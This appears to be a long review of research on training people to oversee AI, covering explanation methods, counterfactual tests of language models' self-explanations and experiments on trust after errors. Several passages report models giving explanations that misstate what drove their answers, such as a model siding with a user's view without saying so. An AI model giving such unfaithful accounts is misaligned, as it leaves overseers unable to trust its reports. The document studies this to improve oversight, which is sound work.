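An item from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows how a counterfactual test works. A classifier labelled this film review positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Participants had to predict its label for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The label stayed positive, which three of six people predicted. They then saw an explanation of the original label. One kind, called LIME, estimates how strongly each word pushed the classifier towards either label. Here "funny" and "moment" pushed it towards positive, while "sucks" pushed it more weakly the other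 way. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with something similar, so a reader could work out that the label would probably stay the same. With an explanation, five of six predicted it. (The review reads as unfavourable, so this looks like a stable pair in which the classifier is wrong twice.)

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, using the film-review classifier and another that estimated from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. They chose the inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them and changed its answer on half of the altered ones. A participant who always expected the classifier to be right, or never expected its answer to change, would therefore have scored about 50%. Everyone predicted the classifier's answers to the same inputs before and after seeing explanations. Without explanations, they were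 right on about 70% of new inputs and 63% of altered ones.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added. Anchor gives a rule under which the classifier's answer should stay the same, Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits, the last of which changes the answer. Composite combines the other four. The left and right halves of the table divide the same predictions in two ways, and each figure has a margin of error between 8 and 13 points.

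| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on income records and Prototype's on altered inputs are statistically significant. Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance, so the evidence for either method is weak.

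The difference between the last two columns matters more for a training course. On altered inputs, where people could see the explanation, the five methods added about 6 points on average. On new inputs, where people had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, the average gain was zero. Some participants said the lessons were hard to retain. These averages are rough, but a course has to help people who are relying on memory, because overseers won't have its examples in front of them when they start work.

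The Decision Boundary condition is the closest of these to training on inconsistent pairs, because it showed people real inputs and a few edits that changed the classifier's answer. In the forward test, people studied 16 cases with such edits and then predicted the classifier's answers on new cases. They did 0.9 points worse than before, with a margin of error of 12 points, so the training could have helped or hurt. The condition differs from training on inconsistent pairs in that the edits could change the input's meaning.

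One film review suggests why the method may have failed. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the explanation showed that the label would switch to negative if "bittersweet" became "sappy", "form" became "link" and "rich" became "unique". Participants then had to predict the label for a version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid events". They could see that changing a few words could flip the label, but not which of the three changes had mattered or whether the new changes resembled that one. Only 7 of the 13 people who saw an explanation of any kind predicted the change to negative.

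People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the classifier's reasons, but their predictions were not reliably more accurate when they gave higher ratings. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. A course designer should therefore test trainees' predictions instead of asking whether the explanations made sense.

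### Explanations that create a false expectation

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of word weights but can mislead in a new way. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, it answered no.

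The two answers do not directly contradict each other, because the questions are about different foods. But if the first answer really depended on pork being uncommon, swapping one pork product for another should not have changed the answer. Each step of the explanation was plausible, yet it led the reader to expect a consistency that the model lacked.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated altered questions for each explanation and asked people what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is

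(altered questions on which the model gives the answer the person inferred) ÷ (altered questions on which the person can infer an answer).

Suppose a person can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to six out of ten altered questions, and the model gives the inferred answer on five of those six. The precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four questions do not count, so an explanation can be precise while implying very little. The researchers therefore also measured generality, which is higher when the questions a person can answer from the explanation are more varied.

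On yes/no questions, where people made the inferences, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. A person who relied on GPT-4's explanations would therefore have wrongly predicted its answer to nearly one altered question in five. Some of these errors may be the readers' fault, because they agreed only moderately on what an explanation implied. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 replaced the human readers and precision was between 85% and 93%. The researchers did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations, so the results do not show that the explanations helped.

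An overseer cannot screen out the misleading explanations by judging how sensible they sound. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another far more (0.38).

### Whether explanations help people or only other models

Hong and Roth, whose edits to yes/no questions came up earlier, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first from its answer to the original question alone and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations evidently made people feel they understood the model better than their predictions justified, and in an overseer this could easily lead to over-reliance.

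Participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation is useful. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also decided the altered question. They did worse when the edit changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, and sometimes a vivid but irrelevant detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this what GPT-4 would answer about police officers. On questions that reversed an assumption of the original, participants were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

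When two language models took the same kind of test, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for one and 31 for the other. The models could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. So large gains for a model are weak evidence that people would benefit.

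This applies to the most extensive recent study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which all the predictors were language models. The researchers tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases such as two heart patients whose records differed in at most two features. They measured what share of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

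gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model gave the explanation. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Most of this benefit did not require a model to have special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. An explanation may help mainly by giving a sensible reason for the answer, which a knowledgeable trainer could also give.

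Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, which is inconsistent with the principle it cited. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

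No explanation can make a model fully predictable if its answers vary at random. The researchers reran two of the models many times to calculate the gain of an ideal predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. This gain was 78% for one model and 91% for the other, while the gain from the actual explanations was about 35% for both. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the failures but not most of them.

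The form of an explanation also affects how well another model can use it to make predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted small models' answers to a second question about the same passage. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when it saw a stock phrase naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer, but by only about 2 points when another model had rewritten such evidence in more fluent prose. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. One model's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models' answers, which indicates that much of the reasoning was about the passage rather than the model.

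### Training models to explain what would change their answers

If a model's explanations are poor guides to its behaviour, developers can try to train it to give better ones. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers to altered inputs. Many of the inputs contained a cue that should not affect the answer, such as the user's opinion or a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. The second model had to predict what the first would answer without the cue.

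In one example, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without using her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it still agreed, but in its reasoning it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong and then wrote that it would adjust its response to match her perspective. A reader could tell that the answer would have been different without her remark. Such an admission would be very useful to an overseer because it identifies the particular output she should doubt. On a set of logic questions, the second model's detection of answers that depended on a cue rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

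The improvement was narrower than this example suggests. Training on more general edits, such as asking the same question about something else, raised the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from changes in the first model's answers, not from more informative reasoning. Training on cues also did not help with general edits, or vice versa. Training on cues that argued for an option did little even for cues that argued against one.

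In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried training on a much wider range of behaviour. Their software searched user conversations, most of them real, for surprising responses, then edited each prompt to find what had caused them. The researchers used the results of these experiments to train two models to explain their own behaviour. Five other language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then read the explanations and predicted which edits would change the behaviour.

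Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest worse. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. Strong predictors could already judge well from the conversation itself, so believing these explanations hurt them more. Mayne and colleagues may have got better results because they used short records with a few clear features, whereas these conversations were long and messy.

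The same two models did much better when the researchers trained them only to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on new conversations, and the improvement carried over to tasks with planted cues. A model can apparently learn to predict the effects of edits without learning to explain them well. But an overseer would have to think of the right edit to ask about, and if she can rerun the model, she could try the edit instead of asking.

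Nobody has tested whether these trained explanations affect people in the same way. If they do, explanations might help a beginner whose predictions are close to guesses but make an experienced overseer worse. A course that uses explanations should therefore test both groups and compare each with people who saw only the model's inputs and answers.

### Using real flips to correct an explanation

An explanation implies that some changes to the input should affect the model's answer and others should not. A trainer can make those changes, run the model and show the overseer the results. Swapping men and women shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong to claim it was following a principle of inaction, and asking about pork belly shows that the explanation given for the BLT answer was also wrong.

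A case from Karvonen and colleagues would suit a course even better. They asked a model to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. An overseer who read only the reasoning might expect a bias towards famous shows, but if she also saw the effect of moving the show, she would learn to check what comes first in the list.

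The flip is most informative if the trainer also shows the results of similar edits. In another case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min). The code adds "min" to a random number below "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers renamed the two inputs and changed nothing else in the code.

| Names of the two inputs | Responses that gave the wrong range |
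|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| a, b | 3% |

Names that sound like limits evidently mislead the model. Programmers can spot such names in new code, so they can apply this lesson at work, unlike a lesson about a photograph's rotation. The series also avoids the problem with the "bittersweet" review, because only the names change. However, it covers only one function, and others may not show the same pattern. Removing the surrounding code hardly changed the error rate (93%), so this stable pair is useful for ruling out that code as the cause.

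Many real flips in a model's answers will not make good lessons for overseers. When the researchers kept only behaviours with a concrete cause, they discarded between a third and two thirds of their test items. They mention flips such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, which nobody could reasonably learn to predict. But an investigation costs one or two dollars, so a trainer can afford to run many and discard most of the results.

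In a course, trainees could read an explanation, predict the model's answer to an altered input and then see the real answer. As with stable pairs, the course should include explanations that are consistent with the model's answers, since readers' inferences were right about four times in five in Chen and colleagues' tests. Trainees should also state their confidence in each prediction, so that the trainer can check whether seeing the real answers makes their confidence match their accuracy again.

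## Experiments on how seen errors change trust and how far distrust spreads

A course that shows trainees a model's real flips also shows them its errors, and they may give up on the model altogether. Ventura and colleagues tested this with inconsistent pairs, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with ordinary errors. In the experiments below, participants usually saw the right answer beside the error, so the results can only suggest how much a course might reduce trust and whether it would do so only for the kind of case it teaches.

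### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for blanket distrust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They forecast how well past students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. The researchers described the model as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts.

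One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and also saw the true results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Before forecasting for ten new students, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a $1 bonus.

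Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen how both the model and their own forecasts performed were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The published test statistic implies a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points, depending on how many people chose the model overall. The gap remained significant for people who had seen the model outperform them.

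Later studies found the same effect, but a smaller one. In one, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The model made only about half as much error as they did, and the same calculation gives a gap of at most 13 points among 410 people. Dietvorst and colleagues then repeated this study with 1,036 people, partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the gap was at most 16 points. It was at most 24 points when people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves. So the aversion is real, at least in these tasks, but the first result was unusually large.

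The table shows people's average confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the first study and the large repeat.

| What people had seen | Model (first study) | Themselves (first study) | Model (large repeat) | Themselves (large repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | 3.34 | 2.83 |
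| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 3.36 | 2.90 |

People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. They had started out more confident in the model, and in the first study that difference disappeared completely. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so a moderate fall in confidence in the model was enough to change many choices.

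People's confidence in themselves matters separately from their confidence in the model. In another of the studies, people seemed less willing to choose the model when any forecast within 20 percentiles earned a bonus, a much easier target. They were about as confident in the model as under stricter rules, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

The admissions model was also not very good. Its bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that it came within 5 percentiles of the truth only 18% of the time, so someone who watched 15 of its forecasts would have seen about 12 misses. People who had expected a sophisticated model had good reason to think less of it, but they were wrong to prefer a forecaster who was even worse. An overseer whose model is right nine times in ten would normally see far fewer errors, but in a course made up of inconsistent pairs, half the answers she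 saw would be wrong.

The studies test such a course only indirectly. Participants made one choice that covered all the later forecasts, whereas an overseer can reject one output and accept the next. *Algorithm Aversion* shows that errors can lead people to reject a better forecaster, but not whether those people would have learned which forecasts to doubt.

### Studies in which people prefer the algorithm

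*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite preference. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This fits the table above, since people who had not yet seen Dietvorst's model at work were also more confident in it than in themselves. Logg and colleagues varied who people thought was giving the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the adviser's record.

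More recent work has mostly asked when people prefer AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, covering 163 studies. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, people tend to prefer humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It argues that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

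Aversion to algorithms may depend partly on what people have to do with the advice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates evaluating advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reports that people strongly prefer human advice when making decisions. Overseers make decisions, so they may be more averse to AI advice than studies of evaluation suggest.

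These averages are a poor guide to the effect of a course, though, because they compare AI with humans and do not isolate what happens after people see an AI err. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, an overseer can also overrule the model case by case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists control over an algorithm's outputs among the remedies researchers have developed for algorithm aversion.

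### How long the loss lasts

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to measure how user trust changes after a short run of bad errors. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. Because the premises were invented, participants could not look up the answers, so the confidence score was their main clue.

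The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The best strategy was to call every answer above 45% confidence right and every other answer wrong, which would have judged about 91% of answers correctly on average. People whose AI behaved this way throughout judged 89% correctly, so they had learned to judge its answers almost as well as possible.

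Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal questions. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the undisturbed group, and they judged only 78% correctly. Five right answers with very low confidence lowered bets less. These figures are rough because each group had only about 30 people, but the difference in bets was highly significant.

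Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet afterwards | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
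| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. Seeing more bad answers lowered bets, but the effect levelled off at about five. Late in the game, people's judgements mostly improved again, but their bets hardly recovered. People who had seen five bad answers ended up with 90% of their judgements correct, close to the best possible score, but still bet 1.5 cents less than the undisturbed group.

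This caution reduced earnings. If the size of a bet is unrelated to whether the judgement is right, a player can expect to earn the average bet multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). Late in the game, that gives about 5.7 cents per question for the undisturbed group and 4.2 cents for people who had seen five bad answers. With the same judgements but the undisturbed group's larger bets, the second group would have earned 5.4 cents. Most of the late loss therefore came from smaller bets rather than less accurate judgements.

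Low bets mean that people doubted their own ability to tell whether the AI was right, not that they thought it was wrong. A player who was sure it was wrong would have bet 10 cents on that. People doubted themselves because the AI's confidence score had failed without warning and they could not know whether it would fail again. An overseer in this state might be accurate but slow, because she would double-check cases she had already judged correctly. In the terms used earlier, her discrimination would be intact and she would not show blanket distrust.

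The game is closer to training on inconsistent pairs than Dietvorst's studies are, because people saw errors and then made decisions about new cases. But they received feedback after every answer, which few overseers get, and no answer contradicted another.

### When the error comes and how serious it is

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to work through 14 images with an AI. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which was always a false alarm. The researchers varied whether this mistake came at the beginning, the end or a random point, and whether a separate group had rated it as severe. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale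 from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. Among the military operators, those whose session ended with a severe mistake rated the AI about 0.85 points lower than those who saw no mistake. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some who had seen a mistake on the first image said they warmed to the AI as it got the rest right.

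Freel and colleagues found no significant differences among the social media moderators and suggest that people forgive errors more easily when less is at stake. That may be true, but a severe final mistake lowered the moderators' trust by 0.55 points too, and with only about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, a real effect of that size could easily fail a strict statistical test. The evidence that timing matters more for severe mistakes also weakened (p = 0.08) when the researchers left out the people who had seen no mistake.

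The experiment measured trust immediately, so a mistake on the last image was also the freshest in memory. Nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted through another 14 images. The practical advice for a course is not to end with the most alarming pair. But ending with a run of right answers could restore trust without teaching anything, which is another reason to test trainees on new cases instead of asking how they feel.

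### How many errors people see, and on which tasks

In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw the overall error rate and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. A successful diagram was worth $0.50. The rules made it sensible for participants to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth, so someone who expected to succeed half the time should have bid $0.25.

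| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success that the bid implies | Success rate that people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but they did not abandon the tool. Between the top row and the bottom one, the success rate they had seen fell by 44% (four more failures in ten), while bids fell by only 22%. The low bids in the top row are harder to interpret. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill, or they may have disliked risk.

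Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more harm than failures on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.16). The experiment was large enough to make an effect of $0.05 unlikely, but an effect of a cent or two would be hard to detect. However, people's general expectations of how much AI would help them fell significantly more after easy failures. In a later analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less when all five failures had been on easy diagrams. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

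Earlier studies gave more reason to expect an effect. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Raux and Dreyfuss found that people lowered their estimates of accuracy more after an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. People seem to assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, so they expect a model that fails at something simple to fail at harder things too, as a person probably would.

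That expectation is unreliable for today's models, which can do hard tasks and fail at easy ones. Anthis and colleagues also cite Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), who studied how people use an AI's answer on one task to predict its performance on another. Seeing an example of what a model can do often does not improve people's predictions about a different task. So an overseer may draw a confident conclusion from a flip and apply it to cases where it does not hold.

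The errors in Anthis's experiment followed a visible pattern, but the published analysis does not test whether people learned it. The analysis compares average bids across groups, without checking whether people who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid less for simple diagrams in particular, as an overseer with a good mental model should.

### Whether distrust spreads from one device to another

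Losing trust in a model is harmless, and even useful, if it happens only where the model is weak, but the distrust may spread to areas where the model is reliable. Aviation researchers studied this question before modern AI, using separate automated aids. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each gauge with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single impression from their experience of both and to rely on both accordingly. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record.

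Some confusion is understandable with only two gauges, because one bad aid makes up half of the system. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), people monitored four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Giving participants information about the aids and feedback on them improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid suggested that they still mostly treated the aids as a unit. Telling overseers that "the model is only weak on blurred photographs" may therefore not stop them from distrusting it on other tasks.

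According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, earlier research found that distrust spread even from one unreliable aid among eight, and that false alarms spread it more than missed problems did. In their own experiments, they asked 94 people to picture a flight, and told about half of them that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Another 120 people pictured a drive in a rental car, and for about half of them the low-fuel light came on with a nearly full tank. People who imagined a failure had less trust in both the failed device and unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the brakes, than people who imagined an uneventful trip. People who said that failing automation gives them negative feelings lost the most trust, but age, income and experience with automation did not predict the loss.

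In another version of the oxygen-mask story, reported in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. These passengers had no information about the other devices and no decisions to make, so the result is weak evidence of how an overseer would behave after weeks with the same model.

Distrust does not always spread. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which people worked with two artificial teammates. Some participants' views of the two teammates became more alike, fewer participants' views grew further apart, and others judged each teammate separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a study in which experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable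 ones, so familiarity with the work may help.

When one classifier handles both blurred and sharp photographs, a surprising failure on one kind is at least weak evidence about the other. An overseer of a single model therefore has reason to let some distrust spread, but may let it spread too far. This differs from watching separate gauges, where a fault in one gauge's aid is no evidence about another aid that works independently.

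### Whether distrust spreads from one task to another

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust of an AI spreads from one type of question to another. They mixed mathematics and trivia questions, labelled each with its type, and made the AI confidently wrong on only one type. Bets on the affected type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other by 0.53 cents. Both falls were significant, and so was the difference in bets between the two types. People had noticed which type was affected, but their bets on the other type still fell more than half as much.

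If this much distrust spreads between topics as clearly labelled as "mathematics" and "trivia", it would probably spread even more when people have to recognise the model's weak area for themselves.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked people's beliefs more closely. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for three tasks of ten questions each, in random order. The AI was right on 30% of questions about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

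People's beliefs carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's belief was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one. This could be partly because some people tend to give high numbers. But when the researchers left the stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual record on the previous task also predicted the next estimate. Since the order was random, that is good evidence that beliefs did carry over.

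A carry-over of 3 or 4 points would change behaviour only slightly. Biswas and colleagues found that when people's estimate of how often the AI is right was 10 points higher, their odds of using it were about 17% to 20% higher. At that rate, the carry-over would move someone who uses the AI half the time by only one or two percentage points. The effect could still matter after a very bad experience. If one person leaves the grammar task thinking the AI is right 40% of the time, and another leaves the picture task thinking it is right 85% of the time, their estimates would be 13 to 19 points apart at the start of the next task, and their rates of using the AI would differ by about five to nine percentage points.

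Biswas and colleagues also review evidence that distrust can spread from one AI to another. Richardson and colleagues found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A course about one model could affect how overseers treat its replacement, even if the replacement doesn't make the same mistakes.

### Why people seem both to overreact and to underreact

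Biswas and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs moved after each answer and compared this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. For someone whose initial belief is worth n past cases, the right step after the t-th answer is

(result − previous belief) / (n + t),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and this belief is worth nine cases, one wrong answer should lower it by 0.80/10, or 8 percentage points. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would be 4 points here.

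The researchers estimated n from participants' own predictions. Before each task, people said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. In effect, they then changed their minds about half as much as they had said they would. Some of this gap may be an artefact, since random noise in the predictions makes people look less responsive than they are. The strictest analysis kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 trials, but looser rules that kept most of the trials gave nearly the same answer.

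This is compatible with algorithm aversion, in which people seem to react too strongly to an algorithm's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues claim that people forgive a human forecaster more readily than an algorithm, but they did not calculate what people should have believed after watching the model. Someone can change her mind about an algorithm more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes and still judge it more harshly than she judges herself.

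The experiments also measured different things, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What people learned about errors | What the researchers measured | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | True results of 10 or 15 forecasts | One choice between model and human | Many abandoned the better forecaster |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | The truth after every question | Judgements and bets | Judgements largely recovered, but bets stayed low |
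| Freel and colleagues | One false alarm in 14 images | One trust rating at the end | Trust fell most after a severe final error |
| Anthis and colleagues | One, three or five failures in ten | Bids for using the tool | Bids fell modestly |
| Biswas and colleagues | The truth after every question | Stated probability and use of the AI | Beliefs moved about half as far as they should |

An all-or-nothing choice can turn a small change of mind into a large change of behaviour. If an overseer thinks the model is right 82% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, cautiously lowering her estimate for the model to 79% would lead her to stop using it entirely if she had to choose one or the other. Dietvorst's participants were in a similar position, because the model began with only a small lead in their confidence. Bids and stated probabilities avoid this problem because they can shift by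 small amounts.

People's prior expectations also matter. People who are told that a model is sophisticated and then see a dozen misses start with expectations that can fall a long way. In Anthis's experiment, by contrast, even people who had seen nine successes in ten bid as if they expected to succeed only about half the time, so their expectations had less room to fall.

Continuing feedback gives people a chance to recover, but Dietvorst's participants had to choose right after watching the forecasts, and Freel's rated their trust right after the last image. Most of Dhuliawala's players got better again at judging answers after many normal questions, though their bets suggest that confidence returns more slowly than skill.

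There may still be disagreement about whether people overreact to errors, because the estimate from Biswas and colleagues combines reactions to right and wrong answers. If people overreacted to errors and hardly responded to successes, the average could still look like underreaction. A separate estimate for errors would help to settle this, and would be more relevant to a course that consists largely of errors.

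### What to expect from pairs that look absurd

Many inconsistent pairs contain an error that no competent person would make. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma will recognise it upside down, and someone who can see two butterflies will still see them when the picture moves by two pixels. Trainees who assume that what is hard for people is also hard for the model will conclude that a classifier which misses such an easy case must do even worse on hard ones. They could be wrong, because the classifier's trouble with rotation may be unrelated to how hard the lesion is for a dermatologist to diagnose.

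Overseers' stated estimates of the model's accuracy should therefore fall more after absurd pairs than after the same number of understandable errors, especially among beginners who know little about AI. Their actual reliance on the model may fall less, since in Anthis's experiment the difference between easy and hard failures was clearer in what people expected of AI than in what they would pay to use it.

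Slow learning offers limited protection. In the earlier example, an imaginary trainee mistook ten inconsistent pairs for a random sample and lowered her estimate of a good model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70. If she learned at half the proper rate, her estimate would fall only to 0.80. Her own accuracy was also 0.80, so any further drop would make her decide every case herself.

Dietvorst and Biswas both found that people also rely on a model less when they feel sure of their own judgement, and an absurd error is by definition on an input that the overseer finds easy. Relying on the model less does little harm on easy cases, since she can check the answer at a glance, but it would do harm on hard cases, where she needs the model most. Her lower confidence in herself on hard cases might keep her relying on it, but Dhuliawala's transfer test suggests that more than half of the lost trust could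 carry over to cases of another kind.

The closest evidence comes from Ventura and colleagues, who showed participants a classifier contradicting itself on distorted photographs. The demonstration did not clearly lower trust, but it was brief and participants had no decisions to make.

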